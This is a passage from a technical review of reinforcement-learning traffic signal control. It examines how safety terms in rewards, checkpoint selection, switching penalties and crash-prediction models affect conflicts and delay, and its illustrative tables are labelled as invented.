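One test run per checkpoint isn't enough to tell reliably whether conflict counts have changed. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used ten one-hour runs for each test, each with a different random seed (the number that determines the simulation's random events), and discarded the first 15 minutes, while the roads filled up. Suppose a checkpoint averages 20 crossing conflicts an hour and a later one averages 26. If the counts vary like crash counts, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about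 7 between two single runs, which is more than the real difference of 6. Over ten runs, the totals would be 200 and 260, a difference of 60, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about 21.

These runs measure the variation caused by random traffic, but training also varies randomly, so researchers also need to train several controllers with the same reward, as Cabrejas Egea and colleagues did. A rise in conflicts in eight out of ten trainings is stronger evidence that the reward is responsible than a rise in only one, which may be due to chance.

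For each checkpoint, researchers should record average waiting time, vehicles served, and phase changes per hour. They should also count rear-end and crossing conflicts separately, in total and per vehicle. The phase changes help explain a rise in conflicts. If crossing conflicts double while the number of phase changes stays the same, the controller has probably started giving turning drivers worse gaps.

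The following invented results are averages over ten test hours, for one controller trained on waiting time at an intersection with permitted left turns.

| Version | Average wait (s) | Vehicles served | Rear-end conflicts | Crossing conflicts | All conflicts per 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | 35 | 1,000 | 210 | 22 | 232 |
| Episode 50 | 41 | 900 | 270 | 18 | 320 |
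| Episode 100 | 29 | 980 | 190 | 17 | 211 |
| Episode 200 | 23 | 1,000 | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Episode 300 | 21 | 1,000 | 142 | 33 | 175 |
| Episode 400 | 20 | 1,000 | 138 | 47 | 185 |

The version from episode 400 has the lowest wait, so it will be installed if wait is the only criterion. Compared with episode 200, it saves each driver an average of 3 seconds but has more than twice as many crossing conflicts. This increase is hard to see in the total because rear-end conflicts keep falling as queues get shorter. Episode 400 also looks safe if the comparison is made only at the end of training, because it has 20 percent fewer conflicts than the fixed-time plan.

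A better rule is to discard every version that has more rear-end or more crossing conflicts per vehicle than the existing signal, then choose the remaining version with the lowest wait, which here is episode 200. The researchers should then test it again on fresh traffic, because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues shows how much the rule for selecting checkpoints matters. When they tested controllers with faulty sensors, delayed signals or different driving behaviour, they reported results from the five best checkpoints, which they call deliberately generous. In their tests of mismatched rewards, they selected candidates by their score on the hidden objective, which could include conflicts. The only method that helped in those tests kept the original controller among its candidates. A city choosing between checkpoints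 should likewise keep its existing signal as an option.

Designers can only choose among the checkpoints that training with the waiting-time reward produces. If crossing conflicts start to rise while waits are still long, no checkpoint will combine short waits with few crossing conflicts, and the designers will have to change the reward or restrict the phases.

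## Adding a weighted safety term to the reward

The most direct way to make a controller avoid conflicts is to subtract them from its reward. If $w_t$ is the waiting added since the last decision, in vehicle-seconds, and $c_t$ is the number of conflicts in the same interval, the reward becomes

$$r_t = -\left(a\,w_t + b\,c_t\right)$$

Doubling both weights doubles every reward but leaves the ranking of the phases unchanged, so only the ratio of $b$ to $a$ matters. With $a$ set to 1, someone still has to choose $b$, the number of vehicle-seconds of waiting that carry the same penalty as one conflict.

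### What one conflict should cost

In the earlier switching example, stopping two cars on the main road saved 36 vehicle-seconds and caused one conflict. With a penalty of $b$ per conflict, the total penalty is 60 for holding the green and 24 + $b$ for switching, so the controller holds the green only if $b$ is above 36. If $b$ is 30, the controller still switches, as it did without the safety term.

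The threshold rises if holding the green also carries risk. Holding it would make two more drivers stop behind the side-street queue. If each has a 30 percent chance of a conflict, switching adds a net 0.4 conflicts, so $b$ has to be above 36 / 0.4 = 90.

One could try to derive $b$ from the monetary costs of delay and crashes. Suppose a driver's time is worth 20 dollars an hour and an average crash costs 100,000 dollars (both figures are invented). The federal study of 83 intersections found about 20,000 simulated conflicts for each real crash, so each conflict would account for 5 dollars of crash costs, or 900 seconds of one driver's time. But that ratio came from a different simulator and varied by type of conflict, so 900 is a rough starting point at best.

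A single weight also makes all conflicts count equally. The controller would add one crossing conflict to remove two rear-end conflicts, even though the crossing conflict may lead to a much worse crash. Designers can avoid this by giving each type of conflict its own weight.

Setting $b$ very high causes a different problem, because discounting limits the total penalty for a long wait. With 10-second decisions and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for a car that never gets a green is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... = 100 vehicle-seconds. If letting a car through causes 0.2 conflicts on average, and a car standing in a queue causes none, the penalty for serving it is 0.2$b$. Once $b$ is above 500, the controller gets a higher reward by never serving the car. The 900 from the money calculation is above this limit. A discount factor of 0.99 would raise the limit to 5,000.

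### Units and normalisation

Researchers often divide each quantity by a typical value before weighting it, so that waiting in the hundreds doesn't swamp conflicts in single digits. With weights $u$ and $v$ and divisors $w_0$ and $c_0$, the reward is

$$r_t = -\left(u\,\frac{w_t}{w_0} + v\,\frac{c_t}{c_0}\right)$$

and the exchange rate is

$$\frac{b}{a} = \frac{v}{u}\cdot\frac{w_0}{c_0}$$

The trade-off between safety and waiting therefore depends on $w_0$ and $c_0$ as well as the weights, so equal weights don't make the two count equally. With $w_0$ = 200 vehicle-seconds and $c_0$ = 5 conflicts, equal weights make a conflict worth 40 vehicle-seconds, and the controller in the original switching example holds the green. With the same weights, raising $c_0$ to 10 lowers a conflict's worth to 20 vehicle-seconds, and the controller switches.

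Scaling a reward term can easily change its effective weight by accident. In *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026), the reward combines waiting, speed and fuel. The text gives divisors of 15 m/s for speed and 50 mL for fuel, but the formula uses 20 and 100. Anyone who built the controller from the formula would give each millilitre of fuel half the weight that the text implies. Alsaqabi multiplies the waiting term by both a scaling constant and a weight of 0.3, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much each second of waiting reduces the reward.

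The formula in the road-partition paper also caps each term at 1, so once waiting reaches 200 seconds, further waiting adds no penalty. A safety term with the same kind of cap would stop discouraging additional conflicts when conflicts were most frequent.

Another mistake is to add a plain conflict count to the change-in-waiting reward that Mundane and colleagues and others use, because conflicts can then carry more weight than intended. Suppose a choice avoids one conflict but raises total waiting by 36 vehicle-seconds at one decision, and the rise has gone by the next. With a discount factor of 0.9, the controller loses 36 and then gets back 32.4, a net loss of 3.6. A $b$ of 4 is therefore enough to favour the choice, whereas $b$ would have to exceed 36 if the reward simply subtracted total waiting.

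The form of the waiting term also affects how well a controller learns. Mundane and colleagues trained one controller on the negative of the waiting time and another on the change in waiting time. In theory, the same behaviour is best under both rewards, but average waiting was 320.1 seconds with the first and 4.4 seconds with the second. Someone who rescales a reward to make room for a safety term could unknowingly make it much harder to learn from.

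### Weighting rewards or weighting values

A designer can combine waiting and safety before the controller learns, by adding them into one reward, or afterwards. To combine them afterwards, the controller learns one set of Q-values for waiting, $Q_w$, and another for safety, $Q_c$. It then picks the phase with the highest weighted sum:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\left[u\,Q_w(s_t,a) + v\,Q_c(s_t,a)\right]$$

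Du and colleagues tested both a weighted reward and weighted values. They took the weighted reward from Khamis and Gomaa (2014), who combined waiting, trip time and collision risk. The weighted values came from Gong, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2020). *Multi-Objective reinforcement learning approach for improving safety at intersections*, their paper, used a crash-risk model to estimate safety.

The table gives results from the invented intersection, where the controllers could choose phases in any order. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

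| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency-only | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| Weighted reward | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Weighted values | 25.47 | 7.3 |
| Fixed-time | 27.38 | 7.0 |

The controller with the weighted reward had shorter delays and fewer collisions than the one with weighted values. It had 97 percent fewer collisions than the efficiency-only controller, and its delay was nearly twice as long but still 27 percent shorter than under the fixed-time plan. The controller with weighted values was barely better than the fixed-time plan on delay and no better on collisions. Over ten runs, the weighted reward led to about 8 collisions and the weighted values to about 73, a difference too large for random traffic to explain.

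One possible reason is that separately learned values can be too optimistic. Each set of Q-values assumes that later choices will suit its own goal. Suppose that picking phase A leads to a decision with three options, with the costs of waiting and conflicts on the same scale:

| Next choice | Waiting cost | Conflict cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Y | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Z | 25 | 25 | 50 |

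The waiting value for phase A is calculated as if the controller will pick X next, with a penalty of 10, and the safety value as if it will pick Y, also with a penalty of 10. These add up to 20, but the controller can't pick both X and Y, and the lowest total penalty it can achieve after A is 50. It would therefore choose A over another phase with a guaranteed penalty of 40. A controller with a single weighted reward has only one estimate for A, which is correctly 50.

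This explanation of Du and colleagues' result is uncertain. The weights could also be responsible, since a different pair might have given either controller a better balance.

Once the weights are fixed, a weighted reward is one number per decision, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning with a table of values applies to it. It is therefore unclear why Du and colleagues say that the weighted-value method is guaranteed to converge while the weighted reward may not be. Neither method is guaranteed to converge with a neural network.

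The result also allows a rough estimate of the delay added per collision avoided. Compared with the efficiency-only controller, the weighted reward added 9.36 to the average delay and prevented 23.7 collisions. If the delay is in seconds and 1,000 vehicles passed in each run, that is about 395 vehicle-seconds per collision. That much delay would be well worth accepting to prevent a real collision, but these collisions happened because the researchers made the simulated drivers reckless.

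Even reckless drivers seldom collide, so a safety term based on collisions is zero for most decisions, and the controller needs a lot of training to learn which choices are dangerous. Near-misses give it more to learn from because they happen more often, and a graded risk score gives it still more. For example, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, which covers robot vehicles at intersections without signals, Islam and Li (2025) penalise each decision to go in proportion to the number of vehicles about to enter on crossing paths.

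### When traffic or the phases change

In Cologne, the weighted reward kept collisions low under cyclic control but not when the controller could choose phases in any order. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the tuning of the two weights and conclude that such rewards are sensitive to their setting. Free phase choice can't be the whole explanation, because the controller that had 0.8 collisions per run at the invented intersection could also choose phases in any order. The test at that intersection also used a different learning algorithm and efficiency reward.

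A weight can stop working when the set of available phases changes, because the trade-off between waiting time and conflicts changes too. Suppose designers tune $b$ to 50 at an intersection with protected left turns, where most risky phase changes save about 30 vehicle-seconds and cause one conflict. The controller avoids them. If the city then allows permitted turns, and one of these saves 60 vehicle-seconds but causes half a conflict on average, the controller will use it unless $b$ is above 120.

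Heavier traffic has a similar effect. At night, switching the signal now may save two cars on the side street 10 seconds each, and this total of 20 vehicle-seconds is less than the penalty of 50 for a conflict. In the rush hour, switching would save twelve cars a total of 120 vehicle-seconds, so the controller switches and a driver on the main road has to brake hard. A value of $b$ that prevents nearly all avoidable conflicts at night may therefore prevent few at peak times.

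The controller is correctly trading waiting time against conflicts at the same rate all day, but avoiding a conflict adds more total waiting time when more people are waiting. Most cities are more likely to want a limit on conflicts, such as no more per vehicle than under the existing signal, and no single $b$ guarantees this at every level of traffic.

Designers can turn a limit into a price by adjusting $b$ during training. After each episode, they raise it if conflicts were above the limit and lower it if they were below:

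$$b \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; b + \eta\,(C - C_{\text{limit}})\right)$$

With a limit of 100 conflicts an hour, a count of 140 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.5, $b$ rises by 20. Du and colleagues mention earlier research on learning under limits like this, but they don't test it on signals. The limit would have to apply separately to quiet and busy hours, or the controller could offset a dangerous rush hour with a safe night.

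### Safety, waiting and carbon in Changsha

The best-known gain from a weighted reward came with a suspiciously small trade-off. Zhang, Chang and colleagues published it in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in 2024, in a study of safety, efficiency and carbon emissions at a simulated intersection in Changsha, China. Mirbakhsh and Azizi (2024), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal's Safety and Efficiency Improvement by Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, appear to describe the same experiment, as the title, method and results closely match. Counting the two articles as independent confirmation of each other would therefore be wrong. The settings and figures given here are from Mirbakhsh and Azizi.

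The simulation ran in SUMO and used traffic filmed during the morning peak. The controller chose among four phases with protected left turns, a minimum green of 10 seconds and a 4-second yellow. Its reward combined new conflicts, the change in waiting time and carbon dioxide emissions. A conflict occurred when a vehicle's time to collision (TTC) with the vehicle ahead was below 3 seconds.

The combined reward led to over 16 percent fewer conflicts and about 4 percent less carbon dioxide than a learned controller that optimised only efficiency. Waiting time was only 0.64 percent higher than under that controller, and 18 percent lower than under a conventional adaptive signal. Comparing the two learned controllers comes close to isolating the effect of the safety term, but the carbon term also changed, and it too may discourage stopping and starting.

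Percentages don't show how much extra waiting is needed to avoid each conflict. If 1,000 vehicles waited 30 seconds each and had 500 conflicts, waiting would rise by 192 vehicle-seconds and conflicts would fall by at least 80, which is about 2.4 vehicle-seconds per conflict avoided. These totals are invented, but any plausible totals would give a figure far below the 36 vehicle-seconds in the switching example.

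In heavy traffic, adding the safety term seems to have reduced waiting as well as conflicts. The combined controller had 18.06 percent fewer conflicts and 14.17 percent less waiting than the efficiency-only one. An efficiency-only controller perfectly trained to minimise the measured waiting would do at least as well on waiting as the combined one, since it could make the same choices. The efficiency-only controller must therefore have been optimising something slightly different from the waiting measured in the test, or it hadn't learned to handle heavy traffic well. In the second case, better training might shrink or widen the gap in conflicts.

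The experiment also provides little evidence about the collisions that Du and colleagues found. The left turns were protected and the safety term counted only encounters between a vehicle and the one ahead, so a crossing conflict would not have affected the reward. With a 3-second threshold, many of the conflicts must have been ordinary stops behind a queue.

**Weights that set themselves.** The controller began with weights of 0.5 for safety and 0.25 each for efficiency and emissions. Mirbakhsh and Azizi say that these mainly affected its early behaviour, because the entropy weight method then recalculated them from the data. In its standard form, this method gives more weight to whatever varies more. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of measure $j$'s total that falls in interval $i$, out of $n$ intervals, then

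$$e_j = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}, \qquad \text{weight}_j = \frac{1-e_j}{\sum_k (1-e_k)}$$

An intersection with 10 conflicts in every interval has $e_j = 1$, so the weight on conflicts is zero, however dangerous those conflicts are. If waiting varies a lot, it gets most of the weight. Calculating weights from variation removes the need to pick them by hand. But while variation is a reasonable guide to how much information a measure carries, it is a poor guide to how much the measure matters, so a city that wants safety to count for half of the reward may not get that weighting.

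In *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority Control For Traffic Safety And Efficiency Optimization*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2024) also use conflicts to measure safety and waiting to measure efficiency when training signals that give priority to public transport.

### Trade-off curves

Researchers can train a controller for each of many weights, rather than justify a single weight, and plot the average wait against conflicts. They then discard any controller if another does better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining controllers form the Pareto front. A city can use it to see how much the average wait would increase with the next reduction in conflicts, which is easier to debate than whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.4.

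A weighted reward can miss part of this curve. Suppose three controllers are possible:

| Controller | Average wait (s) | Conflicts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 |
| B | 23 | 40 |
| C | 25 | 20 |

None of them beats another on both measures. With $b$ in seconds of average wait per hourly conflict, B has a higher reward than A only if $b$ is above 0.3, and a higher reward than C only if $b$ is below 0.1. No weight meets both conditions, so B never maximizes the reward used in training. But a city that wanted the fewest conflicts with an average wait of at most 24 seconds would choose B.

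The work-zone study, *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Optimization*, is a rare attempt to map such a curve for a signal. Its June 2026 version is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Afriyie and colleagues simulated an intersection with a 55 mph limit, where roadworks about 200 feet upstream closed one of two lanes. Each approach had its own green, so no left turns crossed oncoming traffic. The reward rose with speed and fell with stop-and-go driving, the length of the queue behind the roadworks and the risk of merging conflicts. The program estimated that risk from the spacing, relative speed and acceleration of each merging vehicle and its neighbours in both lanes.

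The researchers trained 20 controllers with random reward weights and kept the five that were Pareto-optimal. All outcomes in the table are normalised, and a higher value is better only for speed.

| Controller | Weight on conflict risk | Conflict risk | Queue | Stop-and-go | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| 17 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| 18 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
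| 19 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.75 |

In the table Afriyie and colleagues report, controller 4 is best on all four outcomes, and the other four controllers come in the same order on each. By the usual definition, only controller 4 belongs on the Pareto front. Yet they say that no controller beats all the others on every measure, and take this as proof that the goals conflict. The other four controllers might be on the front because of waiting, queues or pressure at the intersection, which were also part of the comparison but don't appear in the table.

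The weights don't explain the order well either. Controller 4 had the highest weight on conflict risk and the lowest risk, but controller 17 had the lowest weight and the second-lowest risk. Either the goals mostly align at a bottleneck, where a long queue means slow traffic and a lot of awkward merging, or some controllers trained better than others. Training several controllers with the same weights would help distinguish these explanations.

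Over 50 test episodes for each signal, average conflict risk was 0.18 under the learned controller and 0.29 under a detector-based signal that extended its greens for approaching traffic. The longest queue also fell, from 18.4 to 11.2 vehicles. Afriyie and colleagues conclude that building safety into the reward lets one controller improve both safety and traffic flow. But they did not compare it with a learned controller that lacked the safety terms. Shorter queues could reduce merging risk by themselves, so a controller rewarded only for efficiency might have done nearly as well.

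### Discouraging switches

Some designers leave conflicts out and discourage phase changes instead, usually to stop the signal from flickering between phases. The simplest version subtracts a fixed penalty $d$ for each change:

$$r_t = -\left(w_t + d\,x_t\right)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the controller changed phase and 0 otherwise. This needs no speed or distance measurements. If a change causes half a conflict on average, a penalty of 18 vehicle-seconds is equivalent to a price of 36 per conflict.

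However, the average does not distinguish safe changes from dangerous ones. With a penalty of 40, the controller in the switching example keeps the main road green, because switching would save only 36. But it would also keep an empty main road green while three drivers on the side street waited 10 more seconds, because switching would save only 30. A conflict term would allow that change, because no one has to brake for it. When the side-street queue is long enough, the controller switches despite the penalty, whether or not a platoon is coming.

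Mundane and colleagues object that switching penalties and minimum greens make a signal less responsive. Their alternative is to reward momentum, averaged over the $M$ vehicles near the intersection:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} m_i v_i$$

Here $m_i$ is a vehicle's mass and $v_i$ its speed. The reward has no separate term for switching, but a phase change that stops moving vehicles lowers it, so the controller should tend to let a platoon pass before switching. In the main tests every vehicle had a mass of 1, which makes the reward the average speed.

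Over three training runs, this reward gave the highest throughput of the methods Mundane and colleagues tested, 664 vehicles compared with 656 for the change-in-waiting reward. Carbon dioxide emissions were about 12 percent lower, which would fit smoother driving, but waiting time was 16.7 seconds instead of 4.4. They didn't measure conflicts or count phase changes, so their results don't show whether the reward made the signal switch less often or made the intersection safer.

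Using average speed as the safety term may not always help because, like the delay reward, it leaves out the gaps between cars. With discounting, it is also slightly higher for a hard stop than for a gentle one, because a driver who brakes late covers the same distance sooner.

Using real vehicle masses would improve safety in some cases and worsen it in others. In a test with mixed traffic, Mundane and colleagues scaled masses to a 1,500 kg car, so a moving bus counted as much as eight cars and a motorcycle as about 0.13 of a car. A controller that avoids stopping heavy vehicles might catch fewer trucks in the dilemma zone. But stopping a motorcyclist, who has the least protection if the driver behind doesn't brake in time, would barely affect its reward.

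None of these indirect terms deals with permitted left turns. A controller can rarely change phase, keep traffic moving fast and still leave drivers to turn left through small gaps during one long green. At Mundane and colleagues' two-phase intersection, left-turning drivers had to cross oncoming traffic, and the reward favored higher speeds for that traffic.

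## Safety signals from crash models and from language-model preferences

A controller learns slowly from counted conflicts because most decisions produce none. The standard case in the federal timing study had 14 crossing conflicts an hour. A controller that decides every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour, so at least 346 of them would produce no crossing conflicts. If one phase led to 0.04 crossing conflicts per use on average and another led to 0.12, the controller would have to try each phase about 100 times before the difference was twice the typical random variation.

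Conflicts also occur some time after the signal decisions that cause them. If a green ends too early, a driver may brake hard behind the leftover queue 20 or 30 seconds later, after the controller has made two or three more decisions. Counting conflicts requires the position and speed of every vehicle several times a second. A simulator provides these, but wire loops in a real road supply little more than vehicle counts.

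Some researchers therefore replace the count with a score that a model calculates from the state of the traffic at every decision, including the many after which nothing goes wrong. But the controller learns to improve this score, so any error in the model becomes an error in the reward.

### From one signal cycle to a predicted conflict count

Essa built conflict models from video of six locations in two Canadian cities, in doctoral research that Tarek Sayed supervised. The models relate the number of rear-end conflicts in a signal cycle to the traffic in that cycle. One of the simpler ones is

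$$E(Y) = V^{1.571}\,e^{-1.768-1.266P}$$

where $Y$ is the number of conflicts in one lane during one cycle, $V$ is the number of vehicles and $P$ is the platoon ratio, which is higher when more vehicles arrive on green. With 10 vehicles and a platoon ratio of 1, the model predicts 1.8 conflicts. With a ratio of 1.2, it predicts 1.4.

The best-fitting model in the same set has two more inputs:

$$E(Y) = V^{1.239}\,e^{-1.624+0.294A-0.828P+0.119S_{12}}$$

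Here $S_{12}$ is the speed of a shock wave, the moving boundary between flowing and queuing traffic, and $A$ is the shock-wave area, the rough triangle that the standing queue fills on a graph of distance from the stop line against time. The triangle grows while cars join the back of the queue and closes after the green releases the front. *Real-Time Safety Optimization of Connected Vehicle Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, which reuses Essa's functions to advise vehicles on their speed, describes this area as the most significant input.

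The shock-wave area is roughly a measure of waiting time. If each stationary car takes up 7 metres of road, an area of 700 metre-seconds corresponds to about 100 vehicle-seconds of waiting. A controller that learns to reduce the predicted conflicts will therefore usually shorten the queues too.

Essa's reward is the negative sum of the predictions over every lane of every approach. At each decision, the controller either extends the current green or switches to another phase. Essa compared the controller in simulation with a vehicle-actuated signal at two intersections in British Columbia, using traffic recorded there between 9:00 and 18:00.

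| Change from the actuated signal | First intersection | Second intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | −49% | −37% |
| Total delay | −12% | −23% |
| Number of stops | −47% | −27% |
| Longest queue | −23% | −17% |
| 95th-percentile queue | −51% | −28% |

Delay fell although the reward doesn't include it, which makes sense if much of the fall in predicted conflicts came from shrinking the shock-wave area. A learned controller with a queue reward would have shrunk the same area and might have reduced predicted conflicts almost as much. The comparison with an actuated signal therefore can't show how much the safety model contributed.

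The model predicted real conflicts fairly well. Essa compared its predictions with conflicts from 54 hours of video of six approaches. With traffic from a VISSIM simulation as input, its average error was 28.9 percent before he calibrated the simulation and 19.1 percent afterwards. The usual method, which counts conflicts directly from the simulated vehicle paths, had errors of 86.5 percent before calibration and 54.7 percent afterwards. A simulator seems to get queues and volumes about right even when it gets individual near-misses wrong. The models also transferred to two corridors in the United States.

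All of this concerns rear-end conflicts. Essa leaves other conflict types, other road users and coordination between signals to future work. A reward that consists only of his predictions does not account for the safety benefit of protecting left turns.

### Predicting crashes instead of conflicts

Gong and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective reinforcement learning approach for improving safety at intersections*, calibrated a real-time crash-prediction model to supply the safety values for a learned controller. They simulated a single intersection using real traffic data, partly from Seminole County, Florida. The learned controller improved both efficiency and safety compared with the timing that the local authority actually used. They also studied the controller's choices and found rules that a conventional signal could adopt, which would help cities that can't yet install a learned controller.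 For places that need more safety than the learned controller provides, they proposed a hybrid controller.

Du and colleagues tested the same approach and found that it had about as many collisions as a fixed-time plan. Gong and colleagues judged safety with a crash-risk model rather than a collision count, and a controller can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

Crash models also need crash data, and a single intersection has few crashes. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting using artificial intelligence-based video analytics* adds that police records contain too little information about what happened just before a crash. It describes an alternative called extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of events more extreme than any in the data. Engineers use it to estimate crash risk from conflicts, which are more common than crashes.

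In its standard form, the method keeps only the most severe conflict from each cycle. If the severity measure is TTC, the analyst gives it a minus sign, so that a higher value is worse and zero is a collision. The probability that the worst conflict in a cycle is no more severe than $x$ is then

$$G(x)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

where $\mu$ sets the typical severity, $\sigma$ the spread and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. The crash risk of the cycle is the probability of reaching zero, $1-G(0)$.

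Suppose, with invented values, that $\mu$ is −1.5 seconds, $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $\xi$ is −0.2. The crash risk is then about 0.001, or one cycle in a thousand. Because $\xi$ is negative, severity has an upper limit at $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, here +0.5, which is beyond the point of collision. If calmer traffic lowers $\mu$ to −2.2, the limit drops to −0.2. The worst possible conflict then has a TTC of 0.2 seconds, so the predicted crash risk is exactly zero.

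*Machine Learning Study on Two Signalized Intersections* (2023), a summary by the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), describes a controller built on such a model. The inputs were again traffic volume, shock-wave area and platoon ratio. The researchers trained the controller over 500 simulated runs with random traffic volumes and compared it with the existing actuated signal at two intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, using traffic recorded on video in 2012.

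They tried two rewards. One was the risk of collision, which is zero in most cycles and so is somewhat sparse, like a conflict count. The other was the cycle's return level, a severity that traffic would rarely exceed under the model. The return level differs between a cycle whose worst plausible TTC is 0.2 seconds and one where it is 1 second, though both have a collision risk of zero.

| | Actuated signal | Risk-of-collision reward | Return-level reward |
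|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles with crash risk, first intersection | 103 | 18 | 13 |
| Cycles with crash risk, second intersection | 139 | 22 | 29 |
| Travel time per vehicle | – | −16% | −7% |
| Longest queue | – | −14% | −16% |
| Number of stops | – | −32% | −10% |

Across both intersections, risky cycles fell from 242 to 40 with one reward and to 42 with the other. The finer-grained return level therefore brought no clear gain in safety, and it saved less travel time. The share of cycles with crash risk would be a better measure than the count, because the count also depends on the total number of cycles, which falls when a controller makes them longer.

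Reyad (2025), in *Advancing intersection safety with adaptive traffic signal control in evolving connected autonomous vehicle networks*, extended this line of work with one controller that optimises crash risk and mobility together and others that run a corridor of three intersections. Reyad reports that these controllers can improve safety substantially while maintaining or improving mobility.

### When few vehicles are connected

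On a real street, the British Columbia controllers would get their inputs from connected vehicles, which broadcast their position and speed by radio. The shock-wave area depends on where the queue ends, which the controllers can detect only if a car near the back is connected. If 20 percent of cars are connected, a queue of five has a 33 percent chance of containing no connected cars, and this chance falls to 3 percent if half of cars are connected.

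Essa tested the controller with 20, 30, 50 and 100 percent of vehicles connected and found it effective even at low shares. For the extreme-value controller, USDOT reports that crash risk fell by 43 to 45 percent compared with the actuated signal when half the vehicles were connected, but that there may be no significant safety benefit below 20 percent. Reyad nevertheless describes the return-level controller as effective at low shares, which is consistent with USDOT's account if "low" means 20 or 30 percent. A city where only one car in ten is connected shouldn't count on either controller, at least without cameras or other sensors to detect the unconnected vehicles.

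### Predicting the risk of each phase before choosing it

The models above describe a cycle from its traffic, including the queues the signal has produced. In *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model (RECOSAM)*, Chan, Nassir and colleagues (2025) predict the risk of each option before the controller picks one. They work in Melbourne, where traffic drives on the left, so the dangerous turn across oncoming traffic is the right turn.

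They simulated an intersection in VISSIM under random traffic and random signal settings. The signal could use any of seven phase programmes, such as a permitted right turn, a protected right turn followed by a permitted one, or the reverse. They ran each scenario 60 times for 15 minutes and extracted every conflict with a TTC of up to 5 seconds and a post-encroachment time of up to 4 seconds. Then they converted the conflicts to money:

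$$\text{cost}=\sum_{x} e^{-\text{TTC}_x/0.5}\; P_x\, W_x$$

The exponential is the assumed chance that conflict $x$ becomes a crash. $P_x$ is the chance that the crash kills or seriously injures a driver, which depends on the angle of impact and the change in speed. $W_x$ is the amount Australians would pay to avoid a crash of that severity, from 10,338 dollars for property damage to 7.8 million for a death. Under the injury model, a rear-end crash needs about 1.7 times the speed change of a near-side crash before a driver has an even chance of serious injury. The cost therefore depends on the type of conflict, unlike a plain count.

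A machine-learning model then learned to predict this cost from the traffic volumes, the shares of turning vehicles, the preceding red time and the proposed green times. A single model for all seven programmes explained only 21 percent of the variation, while separate models for each programme explained between 52 and 69 percent. The controller can get the predicted cost of each option for the current traffic without running new simulations.

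The predictions look sensible where other evidence exists. In one test, Chan and colleagues set the number of southbound right turns at 20, 90, 120 and 175 per quarter-hour, and picked the option with the lowest predicted cost each time. The chosen options had protected right-turn greens of 0, 5, 20 and 45 seconds, respectively. This fits the federal simulations, in which permitted turns became more dangerous as traffic grew.

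The dollar values are harder to trust. The formula gives a crash probability of about 5 percent at a TTC of 1.5 seconds. The federal study of 83 intersections had 20,000 conflicts per crash, so if it used the usual limit of 1.5 seconds, the formula would predict at least 1,000 crashes for each one in the study. An error in the opposite direction partly offsets this overestimate. The formula multiplies the property-damage cost by the chance of serious injury, so a crash with a 1 percent chance of serious injury costs $103, though the repairs alone would cost $10,338. Chan and colleagues say further research should check whether the safety and delay costs are comparable.

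They also trained a controller to minimise the sum of safety cost and delay cost, with delay valued at 36.3 dollars per vehicle-hour. Each green stage had a permitted part of 10 to 30 seconds and a fixed 5-second protected right turn. The table gives averages over the last 50 of 1,200 one-hour training episodes, with four random seeds per controller.

| Controller trained on | Safety cost ($) | Delay cost ($) | Total ($) | Travel time (s) |
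|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency only | 1,376 | 966 | 2,342 | 44.9 |
| Safety and delay | 1,356 | 1,024 | 2,380 | 46.8 |
| Severity and delay, ignoring crash likelihood | 210,376 | 3,641 | 214,017 | 82.2 |

The combined controller saved 19 dollars of safety cost and added 58 dollars of delay. Chan and colleagues attribute the modest result to the limited choice of greens and to how hard it is to improve several goals at once. The first reason is fair, because the controller couldn't lengthen the protected turn, the setting RECOSAM had favoured in heavy turning traffic.

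But having two goals doesn't explain why the total rose. The reward combined both goals into one dollar total, and the efficiency-only controller reached a lower total with the same set of greens, so the combined controller could have done the same. Training may have stopped at a poor solution, the reward during training may have differed from the total in the table, or the 38-dollar difference may be chance.

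The last row of the table shows that the results depend heavily on the crash-likelihood formula. Without it, every conflict counts as a certain crash, so safety far outweighs delay and travel time nearly doubles. A likelihood wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred would shift the controller's choices in the same way, but less.

RECOSAM also predicts less risk after a longer red and more risk during a longer green. Chan and colleagues recognise that keeping vehicles stationary would therefore appear safe, a flaw shared by Al Rafi and colleagues' conflict reward. Chan and colleagues explain the combined controller's tendency to choose short greens by arguing that long waits on the other road raise the safety cost, but this contradicts their finding that predicted risk is lower after a longer red.

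### C2T: learning from a language model's choices

With a crash model, someone must decide which events count and how much. In *C2T* (April 2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues instead ask a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, which of two traffic situations is better. They argue that the model can draw on something like common sense about safety, comfort and steady flow, which pressure and queue rewards leave out. They tested the method in CityFlow, the simulator that Al Rafi and colleagues used for most of their training.

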